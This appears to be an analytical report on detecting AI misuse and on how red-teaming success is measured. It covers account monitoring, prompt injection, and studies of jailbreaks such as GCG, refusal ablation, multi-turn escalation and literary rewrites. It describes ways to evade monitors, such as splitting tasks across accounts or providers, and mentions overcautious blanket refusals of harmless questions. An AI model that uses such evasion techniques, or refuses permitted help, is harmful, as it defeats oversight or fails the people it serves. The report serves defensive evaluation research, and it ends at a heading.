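The number of answers an attacker needs depends partly on the crime. Redwood Research, which acknowledges having no special knowledge of biosecurity, assumes that would-be bioterrorists lack expertise and need the equivalent of many hours of advice, probably hundreds or thousands of queries. If the most useful help came as an occasional brilliant answer, between one and 30 queries might be dangerous. With a 5% chance of detecting each query, an attacker who needs 30 answers would go unnoticed about 21% of the time, and one who needs a single answer would go unnoticed 95% of the time.

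Missed requests matter less for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for money, so AI would do its damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. Redwood Research estimates that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting criminals to 100,000 queries, so a provider could miss many requests and still meet that goal.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, accepts layers of filtering and monitoring as the best near-term approach, but asks what will happen when models are better than human experts at weapons-relevant work such as finding toxic substances. A single output might then contain what would have taken a team of specialists months to discover. Agents create a related difficulty, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. A monitor then has more evidence to examine, but perhaps only minutes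 to do so.

One option is to block dangerous answers before the user sees them. Blocking can cover more queries than human review, because an innocent user loses only an answer. Redwood Research gives the example of a company that can afford to have people check 0.2% of queries but can reject the most suspicious 2%, or send them to a less capable model. But rejections help attackers learn what gets through. And if a single answer could be catastrophic, the filter has to be nearly perfect, which is the same requirement that made refusals unsatisfactory.

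Another response is to remove the dangerous ability from the model. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, generally favours targeted measures against misuse, because limiting what a model can do also prevents legitimate uses, such as analysing violent fiction. It adds that even blunt limits may be justified if the possible harm is severe. Redwood Research's own plan begins by removing biological data from the main model's training. Only identified customers would have access to a separate model with that knowledge, at perhaps five times the price. So although the plan is meant to work without robust models, it still relies on removing dangerous knowledge from the model most people use.

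### Copies outside the provider's control

Monitoring also works only if the provider can see the traffic, which it cannot do for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* therefore treats the release of weights as a special case, and Redwood Research states that its proposals do not help with such copies at all. Redwood Research would keep the most dangerous models closed until society has strong enough defences against biological weapons, or until other steps in making those weapons are hard enough.

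This objection to monitoring gives refusal training limited support, because a little retraining removes refusals too. It better supports removing harmful knowledge from the model and making that knowledge hard to restore. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that prompts or retraining can reintroduce filtered knowledge. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, as Wang and colleagues recognise, but it has no control over people who run the model elsewhere.

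Even with a closed model, several companies may each see only part of what happens. In the insurer's case, the model's developer might see only its customer, the software firm, and not know which of the three thousand employees sent a request. The software firm might know the employee's account but not whether an e-mail address belongs to a genuine claimant. The insurer knows both. Unless the companies share information, the one with the best monitoring technology may have the least context.

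An attacker can exploit such gaps by giving each provider a harmless-looking part of the task. No provider would then see the full trajectory, however good its monitor.

### New accounts, and other people's

A ban works only if the provider can keep the banned person from returning. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI acknowledged that the perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used a second ChatGPT account despite the company's system for detecting banned users who return.

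Splitting a task between accounts also makes repeated chances of detection less useful. If an attacker spreads 20 steps over 20 accounts, each with a 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one alarm is still about 88%. But the provider may respond by closing one account and leaving the other 19 open. Splitting weakens a trajectory monitor even more, because the steps never appear together in one trajectory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers built on language models are prone to this kind of evasion.

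Wang and colleagues therefore want research on proving users' identities and on detecting "sybils", multiple accounts that one person controls. Redwood Research would require something like a passport for its biological model, so that an account is hard to replace and its owner can face prosecution. It doubts that a company could demand this of everyone who uses a general-purpose model. Imperfect identity checks can still be useful. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, every hour that a novice spends getting a replacement account adds to the effort that misuse requires.

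Prompt injection is different because the attacker may have no account. If the insurer's assistant obeys hidden instructions in a claimant's document, user monitoring will flag the employee who opened it. Banning that employee would punish a victim and leave the fraudster free to send another document. The insurer instead needs a model or agent that resists the instructions, limits on what the assistant may send, or a monitor that can stop the e-mail before it is sent.

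### Who reads the conversations?

A model can refuse a request without anyone storing or reading it, but monitoring an account over weeks requires records, and checking alarms usually requires people. The Frontier Model Forum says that logs help developers find patterns that live filters miss, but that keeping logs and letting employees read users' conversations both raise significant privacy concerns. At the insurer, those conversations might contain the medical histories of customers who never agreed to the assistant's terms and may not know that it exists.

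Redwood Research suggests removing some personal details before review, but it broadly favours telling users that queries to powerful models are not private, and compares such queries to e-mails sent to a contractor. This lack of privacy may be reasonable for a specialised biological model with a few identified customers, but it is harder to accept for a general assistant to which people describe their illnesses and marriages. For sensitive or classified work, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that strictly controlling who gets access may be more appropriate than detailed monitoring.

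Better monitors reduce the intrusion without removing it. In the illustration with 10 million conversations, the second monitor reduces the number that people read from about 10,100 to 186, of which 100 are innocent, but software still examines all 10 million.

Providers then have to decide when an alarm justifies telling the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the shooter's first account to police but found no sign of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it avoids over-enforcement partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. A lower threshold would send police to more people who pose no danger, and even with a more accurate monitor, someone would still have to decide how many such visits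 are acceptable.

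## Reviews of published red teaming: what is tested and how success is counted

Wang and colleagues base their claim that most safety tests ignore deployment on a survey from Google DeepMind, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). Rauh and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations and sorted them by how much of the AI's surroundings each took into account, using three layers from an earlier paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The first layer covers what the AI puts out. At the insurer, a first-layer test might check whether the assistant will write a phishing e-mail. The second layer covers how people interact with the AI, and a test might check whether claims staff notice when its summaries are wrong. The third covers the AI's effects on society, and a test might check whether automated claims handling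 makes insurance harder to get for some groups. Most of the evaluations belonged to the first layer, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim.

The roadmap adds that this neglect leaves entire categories of risk unmeasured. Rauh and colleagues also report missing categories, but as a separate finding. They found few evaluations of malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only four evaluations tested audio output and none tested video, while 95 dealt with toxic language and the misrepresentation of social groups. Of those 95, 23% measured associations between occupations and two genders, and bias by age, religion or disability was largely untested. These numbers partly support the roadmap's claim that researchers study bias at the expense of misuse.

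The survey covers safety evaluations of every kind, so it cannot show what share of red-teaming studies ignore deployment. It also stops at 15 December 2023, before agents became common products, and includes only English-language publications.

Evaluations concentrate on outputs partly because outsiders can query a company's model but usually can't inspect its filters or training data, and because many evaluations come from the announcements that companies publish with a new model. Another reason is that researchers reuse existing tests. The Winogender and WinoBias datasets, for example, originally tested whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of social bias, and the same narrow idea of bias spread to tests of image generators.

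### How researchers choose what to attack

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built or reused public datasets of attacks. All had a background in computing, and 15 were PhD students.

Twenty of them thought of red teaming as a search through every text that someone could type. That space is far too large to cover, so they wanted methods that find successful attacks efficiently. They judged a method by its attack success rate, by how much of the space it covered, and by whether its attacks differed in substance or only by a few words. Some also worried about the cost of sending so many queries to a commercial model. The other two, who came from language processing, thought of red teaming as detecting unacceptable content. They started with examples that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, and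 measured how well a program reproduced the labels.

The interviewees came to the subject in various ways. One had seen Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had found an online community whose members discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, and collected their posts as data. One was testing models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and another had entered a red-teaming competition. The last researcher disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology" and preferred to work on training methods.

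Some of these starting points are realistic, since the Reddit users got past real safeguards. But researchers can search for any text that produces a bad answer without deciding which product is under attack or who would want to attack it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Rauh and colleagues found something similar by counting evaluations.

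The interviews provide little information about red teams inside companies, which often keep such work confidential. The researchers looked for people to invite through public datasets, starting with the most downloaded and cited. Sixteen of the 76 people they invited worked in industry, and only three of those agreed to talk.

### Where the definition of harm comes from

Ruyuan Wan and Adriana Alvarado Garcia, who led the interview study, also led *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of how red-teaming papers decide that an attack has worked. In June 2025, they and their colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. They found 433 papers and kept the 76 that applied red teaming to text-based language models or agents.

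Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model they used as a judge, and 23 gave none. A paper could combine approaches. Fifty-three papers reused an existing list of risks, and four proposed a new one.

What counts as a successful attack therefore often depends on the judge. Just over half the papers used a trained classifier, and nearly half used a language model with written instructions. Fourteen searched the answer for refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotators. The instructions to language models ranged from a detailed set of rules to a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5. One widely used list of refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", so a complete set of instructions for making a bomb would count as a refusal if it contained either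 phrase.

These counts give some support to the roadmap's demand for explicit specifications. Of the 76 papers, 23 do not define harm, so a reader cannot tell which rule the model broke. The sample is limited, however, because Wan and colleagues searched for "red teaming" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline", and may have missed studies that only use the term "jailbreak". They also excluded preprints and company reports.

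### Eight judges and the same answers

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having different judges score the same answers. To produce the answers, they used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, to attack two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B). One attack, GCG, uses the model's parameters to search for text that makes the model less likely to refuse when added after the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, removes a component of the model's internal calculations associated with refusing. Using both attacks on both models produced 2,080 answers.

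The first author labelled the 1,040 answers to GCG by hand, following a written rule and without seeing the other judges' decisions, and marked 48 as successes. The table gives GCG's success rate under each judge and how far each judge differed from the hand labels.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | Successes wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
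| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

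The reported success rate for the same 1,040 answers ranges from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight automated judges rated the same 918 answers as failures and the same ten as successes. Their ratings differed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers labeled as successes by hand.

An overall success rate can also be close to correct when the judge has counted the wrong answers. OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes across the two models, not far from the annotator's 48, but only 13 answers were on both lists. It still agreed with the annotator on 92% of all answers, because most attacks plainly failed. A judge that marked every attack as a failure would have agreed on 95%. Wan and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, while the best judge, GPT-4o with stated criteria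 and a yes-or-no answer, scored 0.81.

Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. Llama 2 was more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%), and that difference remained significant. The hand labels showed no meaningful difference. A paper that used only one of these judges could have recommended either model as safer, depending on which it used.

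Wan and colleagues traced the two results to different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers. At least 32 of these appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation processes only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb as if it were an answer about bombs.

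Other disagreements are about what should count as a successful attack. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. The model had roughly complied, but the story was unlikely to harm anyone. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance from harmful consequences, and their annotation rule weighs the two differently depending on the stakes. Answers about weapons or hacking counted if they gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work, while fake news counted only if someone might believe it. This rule seems sensible, but another team could defend a different one and would get a different success rate from the same answers.

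The same judge can produce different success rates depending on which scores count as success. When a GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, GCG succeeded 4.6% of the time if a rating of 3 or higher counted, but 1.3% of the time if only a 5 counted, as in some published studies.

The experiment was small. It used two small models from 2023 and 2024, both old by the time the paper appeared, and English requests from a single dataset. One of the paper's authors wrote the rule and was also the only human annotator, so the hand labels are one person's considered opinion of what is harmful. The spread between judges could be narrower or wider for current models, but its cause does not depend on the models' age, since any judge has to decide what counts as harmful.

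All eight judges ranked refusal-direction ablation far above GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Any of the judges would be enough to tell which of these two attacks is stronger, but the choice of judge matters when a paper reports an improvement of two or three points.

### What a success rate estimates

A success rate describes only the attacks a team made. To conclude from it that one model is safer than another, the team has to generalise to attacks it did not make. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, compare this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, doctors use those percentages to estimate how future patients would do on each drug. The comparison would not be valid if survival was measured after two years for the new drug and after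 three years for the old one.

In red teaming, the quantity to estimate is the probability that an attack succeeds, which they write as α. It has a definite value only after the team has fixed

- the success criteria, meaning which answers count as a breach;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of attempts.

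The team then estimates α with a particular set of requests and a particular judge. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measurement is valid, meaning that it measures what the team says it measures.

This explains the roadmap's example, in which the attack success rate against the same model is 100% if the team counts only its one successful jailbreak and 1% if it adds 99 useless attempts. The team has changed the population of attacks without saying so, and neither percentage estimates anything a buyer of the product would want to know.

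### One try or four hundred

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the attacker sends the same text each time and the model generates each answer afresh with some randomness. A study could correctly report this attack's success rate as 1% per attempt or about 63% per 100 attempts.

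Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack that varies the model's generation settings and leaves the request unchanged. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for GCG. But the new attack used 49 settings and eight answers for each, so it had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one. With 392 chances, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once. The new attack may still be better than GCG, but this comparison doesn't establish that it is.

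They then repeated the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra attempts. For each of 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 answers under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is.

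The success rate over 49 attempts can rise while the rate for a single answer stays the same, because the single-answer rate is an average and doesn't show how the successes are distributed among the requests. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The rate is 20% for a single answer and still 20% with 49 attempts at each request. If instead every request succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for a single answer is again 20%, but nearly all the requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Raising the temperature moved the models some way from the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

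Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. That baseline succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 (7B). When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

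The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on a high temperature, which people using an ordinary chat window usually cannot set. It is still a serious problem for papers that attribute successes to a new method when repeated attempts alone might have produced them. A new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should have to outperform 50 plain requests.

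A published success rate is of little use for judging a monitored product unless the paper reports how many attempts it assumed, because the provider may close an attacker's account after a few attempts.

### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Even when studies allow the same number of attempts, their success rates can be misleading if the requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Answering these violates no reasonable reading of the policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this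 category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat the policy. The experiment with 50 plain attempts used the same requests, so its 83% success rate should not be read as the share of dangerous requests that models will answer when asked repeatedly.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), from the technology company Infosys, warns that a product test can give a misleading rate if its requests fall outside the product's field, as when a bank's chatbot is tested with requests unrelated to banking. The review proposes scoring requests inside and outside that field separately. This would help a bank interpret the result, but attackers can also send its chatbot requests that have nothing to do with banking.

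The judge's errors can also distort a comparison. If the judge recognises a fraction TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction FPR of failures, the success rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognizes 76% of the successes on the first model and counts 16% of the failures as successes, while on the second model those figures are 90% and 30%. Testing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

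Some evidence suggests that judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one characteristic safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. Some attacks may also cause more judging errors than others, because their nonsense strings can confuse the model into giving rambling answers, which common judges sometimes count as successes.

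False successes matter most when real ones are rare. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the list of refusal phrases misclassified fewer than 3% of the failed attacks as successes. But there were 992 failures and only 48 successes, so 27 of the 68 successes it reported, or 40%, were false. As developers make models more resistant, false successes will make up a growing share of those reported by a judge with a constant false-alarm rate.

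As inexpensive remedies, both groups recommend that researchers write down what counts as success and check the judge against a sample labelled by people, separately for each model and each attack. Wan and colleagues add that papers should report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and that comparisons should use more than one judge if possible. They also found that annotators need relevant knowledge. A programmer can tell whether malicious code would run but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

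### From published practice to safety

These reviews are good evidence of how researchers publish. They show that papers often borrow their definitions of harm and that small differences between success rates may not be meaningful. They are much weaker evidence of what AI companies do privately, and they cannot establish how safe any product is. Rauh and colleagues counted evaluations without checking their quality, so a risk with 20 evaluations is not necessarily better understood than a risk with two. The reviews also don't show that teams with better definitions build safer products.

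Failures found in testing also still matter when their rate is badly measured. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to prove that something can happen. If a tester gets the insurer's assistant to send a stranger's medical file to an outside address, the software firm has a fault to repair, however many attempts the tester made.

Finding no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the team cannot rule out rates below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At 0.3%, a service that received a million such attempts would let about 3,000 through. This estimate also applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. If all 1,000 were single messages, the result gives almost no evidence about whether an attacker could succeed by spreading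 the request over a long conversation.

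## Experiments that move from single prompts to conversations and agents

Wang and colleagues doubt that a low attack success rate on single messages predicts how the same model behaves in a long conversation, or when it controls a web browser. For conversations, they rely partly on experiments that Scale AI published in 2024. Up to three expert attackers worked independently on each harmful request through an ordinary chat window, with a time limit. These human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against models with research defences that had kept automated single-message attacks below a 10% success rate.

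These experiments gave the attackers more turns and also used people instead of programs. A skilled person might have done better than the programs even with a single message. The models are also two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Fifteen closed models

A more recent comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang attacked each model with 2,006 single prompts and in about 97 conversations. Both work for Cisco, which sells products for securing AI and so benefits if customers believe that models are insecure.

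In the conversations, the attacker could react to the model's answers. Conley and Chang sort the attacks into five classes: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting a task into pieces, and gradual escalation. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have.

Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and attacks in conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The table lists ten of the models. For the other five (three Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4), attacks in conversation succeeded between 12% and 14% of the time.

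| Model | Success on single prompts | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

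The two tests rank the models differently. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts and the lowest in conversation. A company that compared GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite only on single prompts would have clearly preferred GPT-5.4, although attacks in conversation succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.4 as against Nova 2 Lite.

It is less clear that the conversations themselves caused the differences. An attacker allowed several turns can stop after the first, so with the same requests and the same way of counting successes, they should succeed at least as often as an attacker limited to one message. Yet success rates against the three Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversation, so the tests must differ in something besides the number of turns.

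One possible explanation for the reversal in ranking is the choice of requests. Conley and Chang do not say that the conversations pursued the same harmful goals as the single prompts. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice produced the most failures on single prompts, while the conversations included categories such as murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. If the Nova models are just more likely to produce profanity, they would do badly on the single-prompt test for a reason unrelated to conversation. Different requests could also partly explain GPT-5.4's ninefold increase. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a model using only one of these tests.

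The most informative comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, because the model and the tests were the same. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. On single prompts, the rate fell only from 34.2% to 24.0%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), reasoning is off by default, and the researchers found no model card or public benchmark that reported such an effect. A customer could therefore about halve or double the risk in conversations by changing one setting, without knowing it. The result covers only one model, and reasoning might help less, or even hurt, in others.

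### What counts as a failed conversation

The smaller differences in Cisco's results may be noise. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only 97 conversations. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if the attacks were independent, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a result of 11.2% plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. If attacks within a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 6.3 points. The order of the eight models between 8% and 16% is therefore largely unsettled, including Nova 2 Lite's first place. The gap between those models and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be noise.

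The published rate is also per attack, not per conversation. About 52 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The share of conversations containing a failure could be as low as 11% if these successes were bunched together, or more than half if each was in a different conversation.

Developers have begun to grade whole conversations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations published on 13 November, draws on the company's experience of testing models. Anthropic argues that people usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to want a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question could be innocent, but the conversation as a whole suggests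 a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends judging the full conversation and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Failing a whole conversation for one bad answer suits harms that a single answer can cause, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. If a model answers badly 2% of the time, independently at each turn, it fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of 20-turn conversations, even though it doesn't get worse as the conversation continues. The judge's errors accumulate too. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers as bad would fail a flawless model in 18% of 20-turn conversations.

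Two things could explain why long conversations do more damage. The attacker may be building up context that weakens the model's refusals, the weakness Wang and colleagues have in mind. Or the attacker may simply be getting more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a plain request 50 times worked nearly as well as the best jailbreaks in an earlier comparison. A similar test here would compare a ten-turn conversation with ten fresh messages to the same model. If the conversation did no better, a provider could protect itself by limiting attempts and would have less reason to retrain the model on long dialogues.

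Anthropic's method for creating conversations has a similar trade-off. One AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says. A fixed script would be easier to repeat, but it stops making sense as soon as the tested model gives an unexpected answer. With a simulated user, the messages differ between repeated tests and between models, and a persuasive simulated user will find more failures than a clumsy one. A comparison of two models therefore depends partly on how well the simulated user can attack each of them.

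The UK government's AI Security Institute has used conversations to test for more specific crimes. Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts on scenarios for romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive (*A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*). Each evaluation tests whether a model can help with a complex crime, which is closer to the defined harm required by the roadmap than a general list of forbidden subjects is. Cisco's success rate, by comparison, counts a leaked system prompt the same as help with a murder.

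Anthropic also criticises tests that only count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly, yet it would fail a person who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Without the second measurement, a developer could improve its results in long conversations by making the model treat anyone who asks a follow-up question as suspect.

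These recommendations are good evidence of what an experienced developer considers wrong with its tests, but they do not measure how much a single-prompt score overstates safety. Anthropic does not propose dropping single prompts. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, reports single-turn and multi-turn tests in separate sections. The single-turn section includes an experimental set of harder requests alongside the ordinary ones.

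### One message in an unfamiliar style

Harder requests may make a large difference to the results of single-message tests. Published tests often use the kind of blunt request that developers have spent years training models to refuse. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026) that relying on such requests makes single-message attacks look like a solved problem when they are not.

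The researchers took harmful requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them in five styles associated with the humanities while keeping the harmful goal. One style turns the request into a story for analysis, and another turns it into a theological dispute. The attacker sends one message, gets no second attempt, and does not adapt the wording to the model under attack.

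Across 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. The weakest style succeeded 37% of the time and the strongest 65%. The same pattern held in all 15 categories of harm. Results ranged from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The size of this effect depends on strict judging. Three language models voted on each answer and were instructed to classify it as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. A safe answer had to refuse the request, explicitly or implicitly, and contain nothing useful for causing harm. A vague, useless essay that took the literary task at face value would not clearly meet this definition. Models mostly refuse plain requests outright, and those refusals are easy to classify, so the instruction about uncertain cases would inflate the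 rate of unsafe answers much more for rewritten requests than for the originals.

The judges' instructions also contained only the answer, not the request, and all three judges were among the 31 models under test. Galisai and colleagues sent uncertain cases and those without a majority to human reviewers, but this would not catch a mistake on which two judges agreed. The true rate for rewritten requests could be well below 55%, but it would have to be less than a tenth of that figure to match the rate for the original requests.

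Six models have published results in both this study and Cisco's. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, is missing from the table because Galisai and colleagues do not say whether its reasoning was on. Rewritten messages succeeded against it 54% of the time, between Cisco's two rates for conversations. The other five compare as follows:

| Model | Conversation (Conley and Chang) | One rewritten message (Galisai and colleagues) |
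|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.7% | 30.2% |

The studies used different requests and judges, so they don't show that one message works better than a conversation against GPT-5.4. But nothing in the table suggests that an attacker needs a conversation to get past a modern model.

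The roadmap describes the harder single-message attacks as isolated flaws that developers can patch quickly, but five styles that work on most of 31 models do not look isolated. The results suggest that many models respond more to the wording of a request than to its purpose, which is how Galisai and colleagues interpret them. A single round of tests cannot show whether developers can patch this weakness quickly. Anthropic's models had an average rate of 17%, so a much lower rate is evidently possible. The experiment does not show how Anthropic achieved it. The attacks went through providers' ordinary APIs, so a filter may have blocked some of them before the model could answer.

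The roadmap's own argument for monitoring is another reason to take single messages seriously. A monitor can track a conversation as it gradually becomes harmful, but with a disguised single message it has only one request and one answer to examine, and a filter trained on blunt requests may miss the disguise too. This matters most where one answer is enough to do harm. Single-message tests therefore deserve lower priority only if they keep using requests that every major model already refuses.

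### The answers a tester did not see

Even a refusal of a well-disguised request is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tester sees only one of the many answers the model could have produced. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several possibilities with different probabilities. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the answers the tester doesn't see.

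Their method starts from a request and builds a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length. An evaluator labels the ending of each branch as harmful or harmless. The probability of reaching harm is then

P(harm) = Σ P(branch), summed over all harmful branches,

where the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that a model begins its answer with an apology 95% of the time and always refuses after doing so. In the other 5% of cases it begins differently, and 60% of those answers turn out to be harmful. The total probability of harm is 3%. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal. A second model that never complies would get the same score, although an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of success against the first.

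The calculation would help a red team decide which requests deserve more attempts, and it could distinguish models whose ordinary success rates look identical. But even with only five options for each token, a continuation of 20 tokens has about 95 trillion branches, so the tree has to be short or leave out unlikely words. A tester also needs the model's probabilities, which are not available for many closed products. And the calculation covers only the request that the tester chose. Earlier messages change the probabilities, so a model with almost no chance of answering that request harmfully on its own could still do so after ten friendly messages.

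### When the chatbot becomes an agent

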